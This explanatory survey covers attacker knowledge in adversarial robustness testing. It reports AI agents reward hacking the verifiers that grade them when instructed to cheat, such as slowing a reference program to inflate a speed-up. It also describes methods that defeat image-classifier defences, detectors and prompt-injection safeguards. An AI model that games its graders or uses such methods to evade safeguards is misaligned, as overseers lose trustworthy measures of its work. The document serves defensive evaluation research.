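# Attacker knowledge in adversarial robustness testing: white-box attacks, held-out evaluators and red-teaming

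## What can an attacker know, and why does it affect the test?

An adversarial robustness test is an experiment in which people or programs attack an AI system or a safeguard around one. Researchers run such tests on image classifiers, which attackers try to fool with slightly altered pictures, on language models whose developers have tried to block certain outputs, and on the programs that grade the work of AI agents. The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A lower rate means a more robust defence. The rate depends on what the experimenters told the attackers beforehand. The same defence can stop nearly all attackers who know nothing about how it works but none who have read its source code.

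Ordinary testing cannot replace testing by an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so the system would almost certainly show no failures. An adversary searching for the failure may still find it quickly.

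### The parties to a test

Four parties matter in a robustness test. The defender builds the system or the safeguard. The test attacker, who may be a person, an optimisation program or another AI model, tries to break it during the experiment. The real attacker appears only once the system is in use, and may know more, have more resources or be more capable than anyone in the test. The evaluator decides whether each attempt counts as a success.

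The attacker in a test matters only as a stand-in for a real one. A threat model describes what that attacker wants, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits which published results a reader can compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. It gives the example of a backdoor that an attacker plants during training and a visual patch that makes a robot do its task badly, whose success rates measure different risks.

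When an AI agent takes a test, the defence is often a verifier, the program or model that decides whether a submission passes, such as a test suite, a scoring script or a judge model. The attacker is then the agent being graded. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) call a verifier hackable if an agent can collect the full reward without really doing what the instruction asks. An agent that does this is reward hacking. Hardening a verifier means patching it so that it rejects exploits and still accepts honest solutions. A verifier that rejected everything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but would be useless, so researchers also report the benign pass rate, the share of honest solution attempts that the verifier accepts.

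A verifier under attack cannot also serve as the evaluator, because it has passed every successful cheat. Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to cheat and collected 4,848 attempts that passed verification. A language model then judged 75% of them to be hacks and the rest to be real solutions to the task. Without this judge, the researchers would have counted those solutions as cheating.

Some tests also use a held-out evaluator, which is a test, judge or attacking model that the builders keep out of a defence's development and use only to measure it. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Flash took part in the hardening, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was the held-out evaluator that attacked the finished verifiers.

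### Levels of access

White-box access means full knowledge of the target, including a model's weights and gradients or a program's source code. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and gradients show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, with or without scores, but can't see the target's internals. A blind attacker has less access than a black-box attacker.

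| Level | Attacking a model | Attacking a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Knows what the model is for, but cannot query it | Sees the task and its working environment, but neither the verifier's source nor its verdicts |
| Black-box, verdicts only | Submits inputs and sees the final label or text | Submits work and sees "pass" or "fail" |
| Black-box with scores | Also sees the probabilities behind each label or word | Also sees a number, such as how many checks passed |
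| Partial knowledge (grey-box) | Knows some of the design, such as the architecture, but not the weights | Knows some of the checks, or exploits that worked elsewhere |
| White-box | Has the architecture, weights and gradients | Reads the full source; the term for this is a verifier-aware attacker |

Researchers divide this range differently. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Apostol Vassilev, one of its authors, divides knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "no-box" for an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access, black-box access with scores, and black-box access to the final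 output alone.

The grey area covers very different situations. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner list what a defender might reveal or hold back: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, the randomness the model uses when it runs, and permission to query it. Attackers can't always be ranked by how much they know, because one may have the training data but no permission to query the model, while another may have a million queries but no training data. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would grant any attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

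White-box access gives an attacker at least as much power as black-box access, because an attacker with a complete copy of the target can query that copy. Carlini and colleagues conclude that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not vice versa. For a verifier, this ordering holds only if the attacker can also run the copy. An agent may be able to read a scoring script but not run it, because it lacks the hidden data or the hardware.

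Access to a defence makes a test more informative only if the attacker uses that access. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the defence being tested. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks that testers reuse unchanged against every defence. A tester who has the full source code but runs a static attack set may call the test white-box, but learns little more than an outsider would.

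### Feedback, budget and skill

Reports of robustness tests often don't separate an attacker's knowledge from other advantages. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes knowledge from capability, which is what the attacker can alter. For example, an attacker may have every training example but be unable to change any of them. Feedback, computing budget and skill are harder to separate from knowledge because each can make up for a lack of it.

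Feedback is what the target returns during an attack. A verifier-aware attacker who may submit only once gets no useful feedback. A black-box attacker who sees scores starts without knowing the target's internals but learns a little from every reply, so many submissions can gradually make up for not having the source code.

An attacker's budget covers submissions, computing time and money. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large computing resources at all three levels of access because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They concede that some real mechanisms are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't think this describes a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly argue that if an attack succeeds equally often against two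 defences, the one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than the one that takes one second.

Attackers with the same information and budget can still differ in skill, as experiments with AI models show. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had three models attack the original verifiers of 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents, without hints or source code. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 43.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 69.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 23.2%. Because all three had the same information, the spread reflects differences in their skill and perhaps also in how readily each one cheats when told to. The same data show the effect of budget. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 found at least one working exploit on 87.3% of the tasks, although it had no more knowledge or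 skill than in a single attempt.

### The best possible attack and the attacks in a test

A little notation keeps these quantities apart. Let D be the defence, I the information the attacker has, and B the budget. Write A(I, B) for the set of all attacks that use only I and cost no more than B. The best achievable success rate is then

ASR*(D; I, B) = the maximum, over all attacks a in A(I, B), of the probability that a succeeds against D.

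The probability must be taken over everything the attacker does not know, including the hidden parts of the defence. Otherwise, a fixed guess that happened to be right would count as a perfect attack that needs no information. The formula does not include skill because it takes the maximum over every attack anyone could devise. Skill determines how close a particular attacker comes to that maximum.

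More information cannot lower ASR*. If I′ contains everything in I plus more, then every attack in A(I, B) is also in A(I′, B), because the better-informed attacker can ignore the addition. The maximum over A(I′, B) is therefore at least as high. The argument requires that the new information add to the old rather than replace it, and that reading it not use up the budget. A larger budget cannot lower ASR* either, for the same reason.

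No test computes ASR*. Testers run only some of the attacks in the set, so the rate they measure is a lower bound on ASR*, apart from sampling error. A high rate therefore proves that a defence is weak, but a low rate proves only that these particular attacks failed. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and that establishing that a defence works would require showing that no attack gets past it. For image classifiers, they write the ideal quantity as the worst loss that any permitted alteration can cause, averaged over the test images. A computer could in principle find this by trying every alteration, but that is almost never feasible in practice. For some specially built networks, researchers can prove a lower bound on robustness that holds against any attack, but only for the particular inputs the proof covers.

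The measured rates are only lower bounds, so a better-informed attacker can have a lower measured rate than a less-informed one. Zeng and colleagues tested agents on 53 tasks from KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Opus 5 cheated the original verifiers in 93.1% of attempts without hints, but in only 67.9% when the researchers guided it with publicly documented exploits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell, from 50.9% to 27.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol's rose slightly, from 85.5% to 88.7%. An attacker with hints can ignore them, so 93.1% is also a lower bound for Opus 5 with hints, and a tighter one than 67.9%.

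The most likely explanation is that a hint steers attempts towards one known exploit and away from whatever the model would have found for itself. Zeng and colleagues suggest something similar for Terminal Bench. After they moved grading into a separate sandbox, hinted attacks did worse than unhinted ones for all three models, and they attribute this to fixed advice losing its relevance once the environment changes. In tests of image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues treat black-box attacks beating white-box attacks as a sign that the white-box attack is faulty. They recommend that testers look at the cases where only the black-box attack succeeded and repair the white-box attack.

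A test can also miss an attack even when the attacker has all the information needed to carry it out. On one KernelBench task, the verifier computed speed by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. Zhong and colleagues' verifier-aware attacker noticed this, slowed the reference program down and earned a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Zhong and colleagues remark that the idea does not strictly require the source code. Verifier-aware attackers used it successfully twice, but none of 49 blind attempts on the task found it, so a blind test would have put the exploit's success rate at zero.

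### A worked example

Suppose a task requires a finished program to have 20 properties, but the verifier checks only 3 of them. It checks the same 3 every time, and which 3 is secret. An attacker can fake any 3 properties in a submission, but no more. The attacker knows these rules but has no reason to think any set of 3 is more likely to be checked than another.

There are (20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140 ways to choose 3 properties from 20. A blind attacker with one guess passes with probability 1/1,140, or about 0.09%. With a hundred different guesses, the attacker passes with probability 100/1,140, or about 8.8%. An attacker who reads the source always passes on the first attempt.

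All of these figures describe the same verifier. The rise from 0.09% to 8.8% comes only from the larger budget, and it appears only if the evaluator measures whether any of the hundred submissions passed. The average ASR per attempt is still 0.09%. Partial knowledge gives success rates between those of a blind attacker and one who has read the source. An attacker who has learned one of the three checks has 171 pairs left to choose from and passes with probability 0.6% on a single guess; one who has learned two passes with probability 5.6%. Without feedback, a blind attacker needs all 1,140 submissions to be as certain of passing as an attacker who has read the source. Informative scores would shorten the search a great deal.

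The assumption that all sets are equally likely favours the defender. Programmers tend to check the properties that are easy to check, and a skilled attacker would start with those. If a verifier checked all 20 properties, blind and verifier-aware attackers would both succeed 0% of the time, because a cheat can fake only 3.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

Long before machine learning, cryptographers decided that defenders should assume the enemy knows a cipher's design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Users have to protect only the key, a short secret that they can change at will.

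In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system, meaning all the possible encipherments and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. He defended this assumption in two ways against the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. First, if the enemy is unsure which of several types of cipher is in use, the choice of type counts as part of the key, and the theory still applies. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a sender must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Shannon also observed that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy. The verifier with three fixed checks is such a system, and it would need something like a secret random seed to serve as a key.

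Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and limit what a defender may treat as a secret key. The key must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Randomness generated afresh at each run can count as a key, as long as the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not count, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

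Relying on a hidden design is called security through obscurity, and there is a reasonable argument for it, since secrecy slows the attacker down. The American security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, sees nothing wrong with keeping a design secret once it is strong enough to survive exposure, because the secret is one more obstacle. His example is the German Enigma machine. One obstacle for the British codebreakers was that they did not know how the keyboard was wired to the rotors, a connection that no key controlled. Bellovin advises taking the extra protection but never relying on it.

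Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy address different questions. The principle concerns whether a defence is sound, which calls for measuring ASR* with an attacker who has a large budget and knows everything but the key. Secrecy matters when the question is how soon someone will break the defence, because an attacker's ignorance causes a delay that can be measured. If the verifier with three secret checks accepts ten submissions a day, a blind attacker who tries one set after another needs about 57 days on average. That delay may be enough for a short-lived contest, but it ends if the source leaks, and the success rate then rises to 100%.

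Both questions matter for the verifiers of AI agents. Zhong and colleagues want to protect against blind attackers, because an agent in training or under evaluation normally sees the task and its environment but not the verifier's source code. They have also published their hardened verifiers, so a later model could have read a verifier's code before encountering it.

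## Why did defences of image classifiers fail once attackers knew how they worked?

Designers of image-classifier defences published their methods, and often their code. Between 2017 and 2020, other researchers used this material to break most of the defences they examined. Many of the designers had claimed white-box robustness and had attacked their own models with full access. Their attacks failed, but often because the attacks themselves were faulty. Much of today's advice on robustness testing comes from identifying those faults.

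### Adversarial examples

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier f and a picture x with correct label y, an altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and x′ is within a set distance ε of x. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses a specific wrong label t and needs f(x′) = t.

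Researchers measure the distance in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8, a change people barely notice.

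Papers in this field usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack lowers this number and can push it below the 10% that random guessing would score on CIFAR-10, because the attacker steers the classifier towards errors.

### Attacks at each level of access

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient and follow it to make the classifier more wrong. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of x and repeats the step

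xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) ).

L is a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss for each colour value, and the sign function keeps only its direction, up or down. The attacker moves each value by the step size α in that direction. Proj then moves any value past the limit back to it. If a colour value starts at 100, the limit is 8, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. This version is for the L∞ distance; other distances need a different step and projection.

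An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient. The attacker shifts the picture x a small distance h in some direction v, then the same distance the other way, and calculates (L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)) / (2h), where L is the loss. Each estimate takes two queries. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so measuring each one separately would take 6,144 queries for a single step. Attackers use fewer queries by trying random directions that change many values at once.

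An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure a slope, because a tiny change to the picture almost never changes the label. The attacker can instead start from a very different picture that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards x, checking at each step that the label is still wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note that label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving.

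An attacker who cannot query the target can try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and hoping that the resulting images also fool the target. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained two models, each on a different half of the training data, and attacked the first. The second misclassified 98% of the resulting images. The alterations were large, with a mean L2 distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a white-box attack on an undefended model.

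Transfer attacks work less well when the attacker can alter the image only slightly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claim that a defence keeps, say, 40% accuracy under attack.

### How gradient masking works

A defence masks gradients when it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the classifier's errors. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended classifier whose final scores are rounded to, say, the sixth decimal place. The rounding removes the useful gradient, but almost every picture keeps its label, so nearly all the adversarial examples that worked before still work.

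But the rounding turns the smooth scores into a staircase with flat steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays at its random starting point. The classifier will probably label that picture correctly, and the tester will record a failed attack. If this happens across the test set, accuracy under attack looks almost as high as accuracy on unaltered pictures.

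An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it from a copy of the classifier, attack the smooth scores underneath and submit the result to the real one. An attacker who sees only scores can also succeed by comparing points far enough apart for their scores to differ.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three ways a defence's design can cause this problem. Some defences contain an operation, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the picture through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

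Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed a way to replace a missing gradient with an approximation. Many defences first clean the picture with a function g and then classify the result, so the full defence is f(g(x)). If g has no gradient but its output looks much like its input, the attacker can pretend that g leaves the picture unchanged when computing the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

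The attacker still runs the real g to get the classifier's output and uses the substitute only for the gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Using the substitute for both the output and the gradient worked much less well against some defences and not at all against others. For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws at each step.

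Thermometer encoding is one of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke this way. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. Because the code changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. The designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and his colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. With thermometer encoding alone, it fell to 0%.

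### The retests of 2018 and 2020

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven defences relied on obstructed gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two used forms of adversarial training and did not obstruct gradients, and the researchers could not refute the claims made for them. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a limit of about 8/255.

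Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise with thirteen newer defences from ICLR and two other major conferences, and got around all of them. The table lists the defences from both studies whose original and retested accuracies are directly comparable. Datasets and limits differ between rows, so accuracies can be compared only within a row.

| Defence | How it changes the classifier | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy in retest |
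|---|---|---|---|
| *2018 study* | | | |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Encodes colours as rows of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
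| *2020 study* | | | |
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines classifiers trained on different tasks | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines models trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with others | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes pixels and reconstructs them | 50% | 32% |
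| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector for each label | 55% | 37% |

Not every defence's accuracy fell to zero, but much of what remained came from adversarial training. The model underneath mixup inference, for example, had 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so the blending added little or nothing. Some additions lowered accuracy, as in ME-Net, which ended at 32% although adversarial training alone gave the same type of network over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in ME-Net's training was too weak to find the worst examples, so the model never learned to resist them.

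The 2020 results are more surprising because most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Designers made the code for all thirteen defences available, so the retests needed no secret information.

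Most of the drop in ensemble diversity's accuracy came from changing ordinary attack settings. The designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps then brought it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, brought it to zero. The attackers achieved this by using their existing access more effectively, without learning anything new about the defence.

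Other designers tested their defence with an attack that had the wrong goal. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each label its own detector and accepts a picture if the detector for its predicted label is confident enough. In one version, a separate classifier predicts the label. The designers attacked this version by trying to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels, although they had to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried each wrong label in turn and raised only that label's score, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defence to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

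### When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack

In the original test of thermometer encoding, the designers' white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, but a black-box attack using adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced it to 67%. The white-box attack was therefore faulty, since an attacker with more knowledge of the model should do at least as well. When this happens in a test of a classifier, researchers usually suspect gradient masking.

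Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list related warning signs:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger permitted alteration does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the alteration still fails on some pictures.

The last sign can expose a false result without any new attack. A defence based on error-correcting codes reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy with an L∞ limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier that gives all these grey pictures the same label can be right about only one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures, so a competent attack must reduce accuracy to far below 40%. Tramèr and colleagues found calculations in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed these calculations when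 attacking and made further improvements to the attack.

A defence can pass these checks and still be weak, so testers should give the white-box attacker every kind of attack and, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend, count the attacker's best result for each picture. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 0%.

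### AutoAttack and AttackBench

Many of the faulty tests used too few steps or a badly chosen step size. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, avoids much of this problem by running several attacks that need no manual tuning. It became a standard minimum test for image classifiers. AutoAttack computes new alterations for each defence, but its set of attacks is static, so it does not redesign its search around how the defence works.

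AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study. It succeeded only partially against two of them, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defences that reject suspicious pictures, because it tries to change the label and ignores the rejection rule. Tramèr and colleagues also argue more generally that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. A low success rate for AutoAttack is therefore a reason to design an adaptive attack.

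Even a well-designed attack may contain programming errors. One of the thirteen defences measured how many PGD steps it took to change a picture's label, but its designers' version of PGD left out the sign function. The steps shrank with the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or smaller when a classifier is confident. The designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another. Tramèr and colleagues normally expect a gap of a few percentage points at most, so they inspected the code.

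AttackBench, a system for comparing attacks, shows that faulty implementations remain a problem. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection. Every attack gets the same number of calculations. For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy against the size of the permitted alteration and combines the best results from all the attacks into one curve. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to the combined one, and a score of 100% means that the two coincide.

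On CIFAR-10, an improved form of PGD called APGD had an optimality score of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The score measures how close an attack comes to the best of the attacks compared. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences between libraries to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A tester with full access to a model who ran APGD from the second library could still report a fragile model as robust. Testers should therefore name the implementation and check it first on a model they know to be weak. Even an attack with a high score may miss a weakness in a new defence, because all the attacks compared may miss it.

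### Detectors and the joint objective

Some designers gave up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and tried to reject them instead. A detector, which is an early kind of verifier, accepts or rejects each picture, so the attacker has to fool both the detector and the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know a detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its weights. The third knew its type and how the designers had trained it, but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

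Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Their standard attack on a classifier looks for a picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term keeps the alteration small. The second, ℓ, is a penalty that falls as the target label's score overtakes the scores of the other labels, and c sets the balance between the two. The attack knows nothing about a detector. To include one, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into a single imaginary classifier G with an extra label, "adversarial". If the real classifier has N labels with scores Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector's score D is positive when it rejects a picture, then

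G(x)ᵢ = Zᵢ(x) for the N ordinary labels,

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · max Zⱼ(x) for the extra label.

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If D is 0.5, the extra label scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, so G labels the picture "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra label scores 4, so G chooses the ordinary label that scored 8. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, any picture to which G assigns the target label fools the real classifier and gets past the detector. The attacker can therefore run the standard attack with G's scores in place of the classifier's.

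One detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. With the joint objective, the attack succeeded every time, and the mean alteration grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. For a detector that measured how typical a picture's internal features were, Carlini and Wagner instead added a second penalty to the objective:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)),

where ℓ₂ is positive while the features look too unusual and zero once they look typical. This also worked on MNIST, but the mean alteration rose to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice it. That detector did make the attack harder on this dataset.

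Tests in which the attacker didn't know about the detector had misled designers, because the detectors had learned to recognise traces left by particular attacks. One detector relied on unusual patterns in the finer components of a picture. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the borders of MNIST pictures, which are almost always black in the originals but slightly brighter after an ordinary attack. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the borders. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such borders, and on them the difference between original and attacked pictures disappeared.

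Recent detectors must also withstand attackers who know how they work. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network as a verifier. The verifier rejects a picture if it gives too little probability to the classifier's label, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of unaltered pictures. Its training includes adversarial examples that target both networks, so it learns from attempts to evade its own rejection rule.

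They then attacked this verifier and four simpler detectors, each through its own score. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 57.2% of the pictures that fooled the classifier still got past the new verifier, compared with 98% to 100% for the other four. Training against informed attackers clearly helped, since removing the adversarial part of the training raised the new verifier's rate from 53.8% to 99.8% in a separate comparison.

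The protection also depended on how the test measured changes to the image. Under an L2 attack on CIFAR-10, 95.6% of the successful adversarial examples got past the verifier, compared with 37.6% on STL-10, another image dataset.

Two more L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 gave almost the same result as the first, at 57.5% and 57.1%. One was APGD, and the other used PGD to refine AutoAttack's images against the verifier, which AutoAttack does not do itself. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three attacks rely on similar gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that if one such attack fails, its close relatives will probably fail too. An independent team using different methods might therefore get more than 57% of its attacks past the verifier.

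## How much does knowledge of a safeguard raise attack success against language models?

A jailbreak is a prompt a user sends to get a language model to produce output its developers have tried to block. A prompt injection is an instruction a third party hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

Developers of safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injections have mostly tested them with fixed sets of attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve of these safeguards. Attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Knowledge of the safeguards explains only part of that rise.

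### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The twelve defences fall into four groups. The rates below are for automated attacks, and the filters were tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model.

| Kind | How it works | Attack success rate (ASR) in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text to the model's prompt | Spotlighting, over 95%; Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
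| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model blocks suspicious text | PromptGuard, 94%; Protect AI, 90%; Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Looks for injections using information that the designers assume the attacker lacks | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo is a collection of tasks for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Its static attacks succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same collection.

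Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results, and uses the most promising inputs to produce the next batch. Gradient attacks use the target's weights to choose better words. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. Search attacks use a language model to rewrite earlier attempts. The fourth kind relies on human attackers. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand because automatic judges can be fooled.

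White-box access to the weights mattered much less than it had for image classifiers. Attacks that computed no gradients of the target model broke all twelve defences. The researchers used gradients only against RPO, where reinforcement learning did slightly better (98% against 96%). They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable because text can change only in whole tokens and a small change of wording can shift the output unpredictably.

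### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and learned whether they had succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be in place.

The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The competition's participants collectively succeeded in all 29 without knowing which safeguard they faced.

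Much of that advantage came from the number of people attacking. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A crowd makes many independent starts on each scenario, whereas the search made only one. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to improve considerably with several starts.

### How much of the rise comes from knowledge?

Several things changed at once between the original tests and the retests. The new attackers searched for attacks instead of reusing old ones, had more computing power and got feedback. Their knowledge also differed by method. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, the search attacker saw each filter's confidence score, and the human participants knew nothing about the defences.

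Results for models without any added defence help separate these causes, because the only safeguards an attacker could know about are those the developers trained into the model. The table gives the ASR of AgentDojo's static attack and of the automated search on the same set of tasks.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
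| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Switching from a static attack to a search with feedback raises attack success about as much without a defence as with one. Most of the increase therefore comes from the search itself and is little evidence of how much knowing the defence helps.

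The search columns show how much each defence helps against a capable attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowers the attack success rate by one percentage point and PIGuard lowers it by 29. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting's apparent benefit on GPT-5 Mini is harder to interpret because the search's results vary a lot between runs.

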